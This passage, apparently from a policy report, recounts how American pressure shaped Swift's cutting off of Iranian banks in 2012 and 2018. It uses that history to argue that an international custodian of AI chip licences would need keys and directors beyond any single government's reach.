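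The 2012 pressure on Swift to cut off Iran began in Washington. The Obama administration's Treasury warned senators that sanctioning Swift could damage its cooperation on tracking illicit money, according to FDD (2018), an advocacy group that favoured cutting Iran off. The senators pressed ahead. In February a senior EU diplomat told Blenkinsop, a Reuters reporter, "We are forced to look at it when Congress does". American pressure therefore helped produce the EU regulation that Swift obeyed a month later.

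Swift's cooperative ownership gave the United States another way to apply pressure. Later in 2012, Congress authorised sanctions on financial messaging services. FDD argued that the president could use this law against Swift's officials or the banks represented on its board, without interrupting the network. Those banks needed access to dollars, so they would have had a strong reason to give in.

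In November 2018, American and European law conflicted directly. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported that Washington had threatened Swift with sanctions, while the EU had tried to bar it from complying. Swift suspended some Iranian banks' access, as Washington wanted.

Europe had more success in protecting its data. It moved European messages off American servers, which protected them when Swift's neutral status had not. An international custodian of chip licences would similarly need to keep its keys where no single government could seize them. It would also need directors and suppliers that could survive losing American business, which no maker of leading AI chips could do today.
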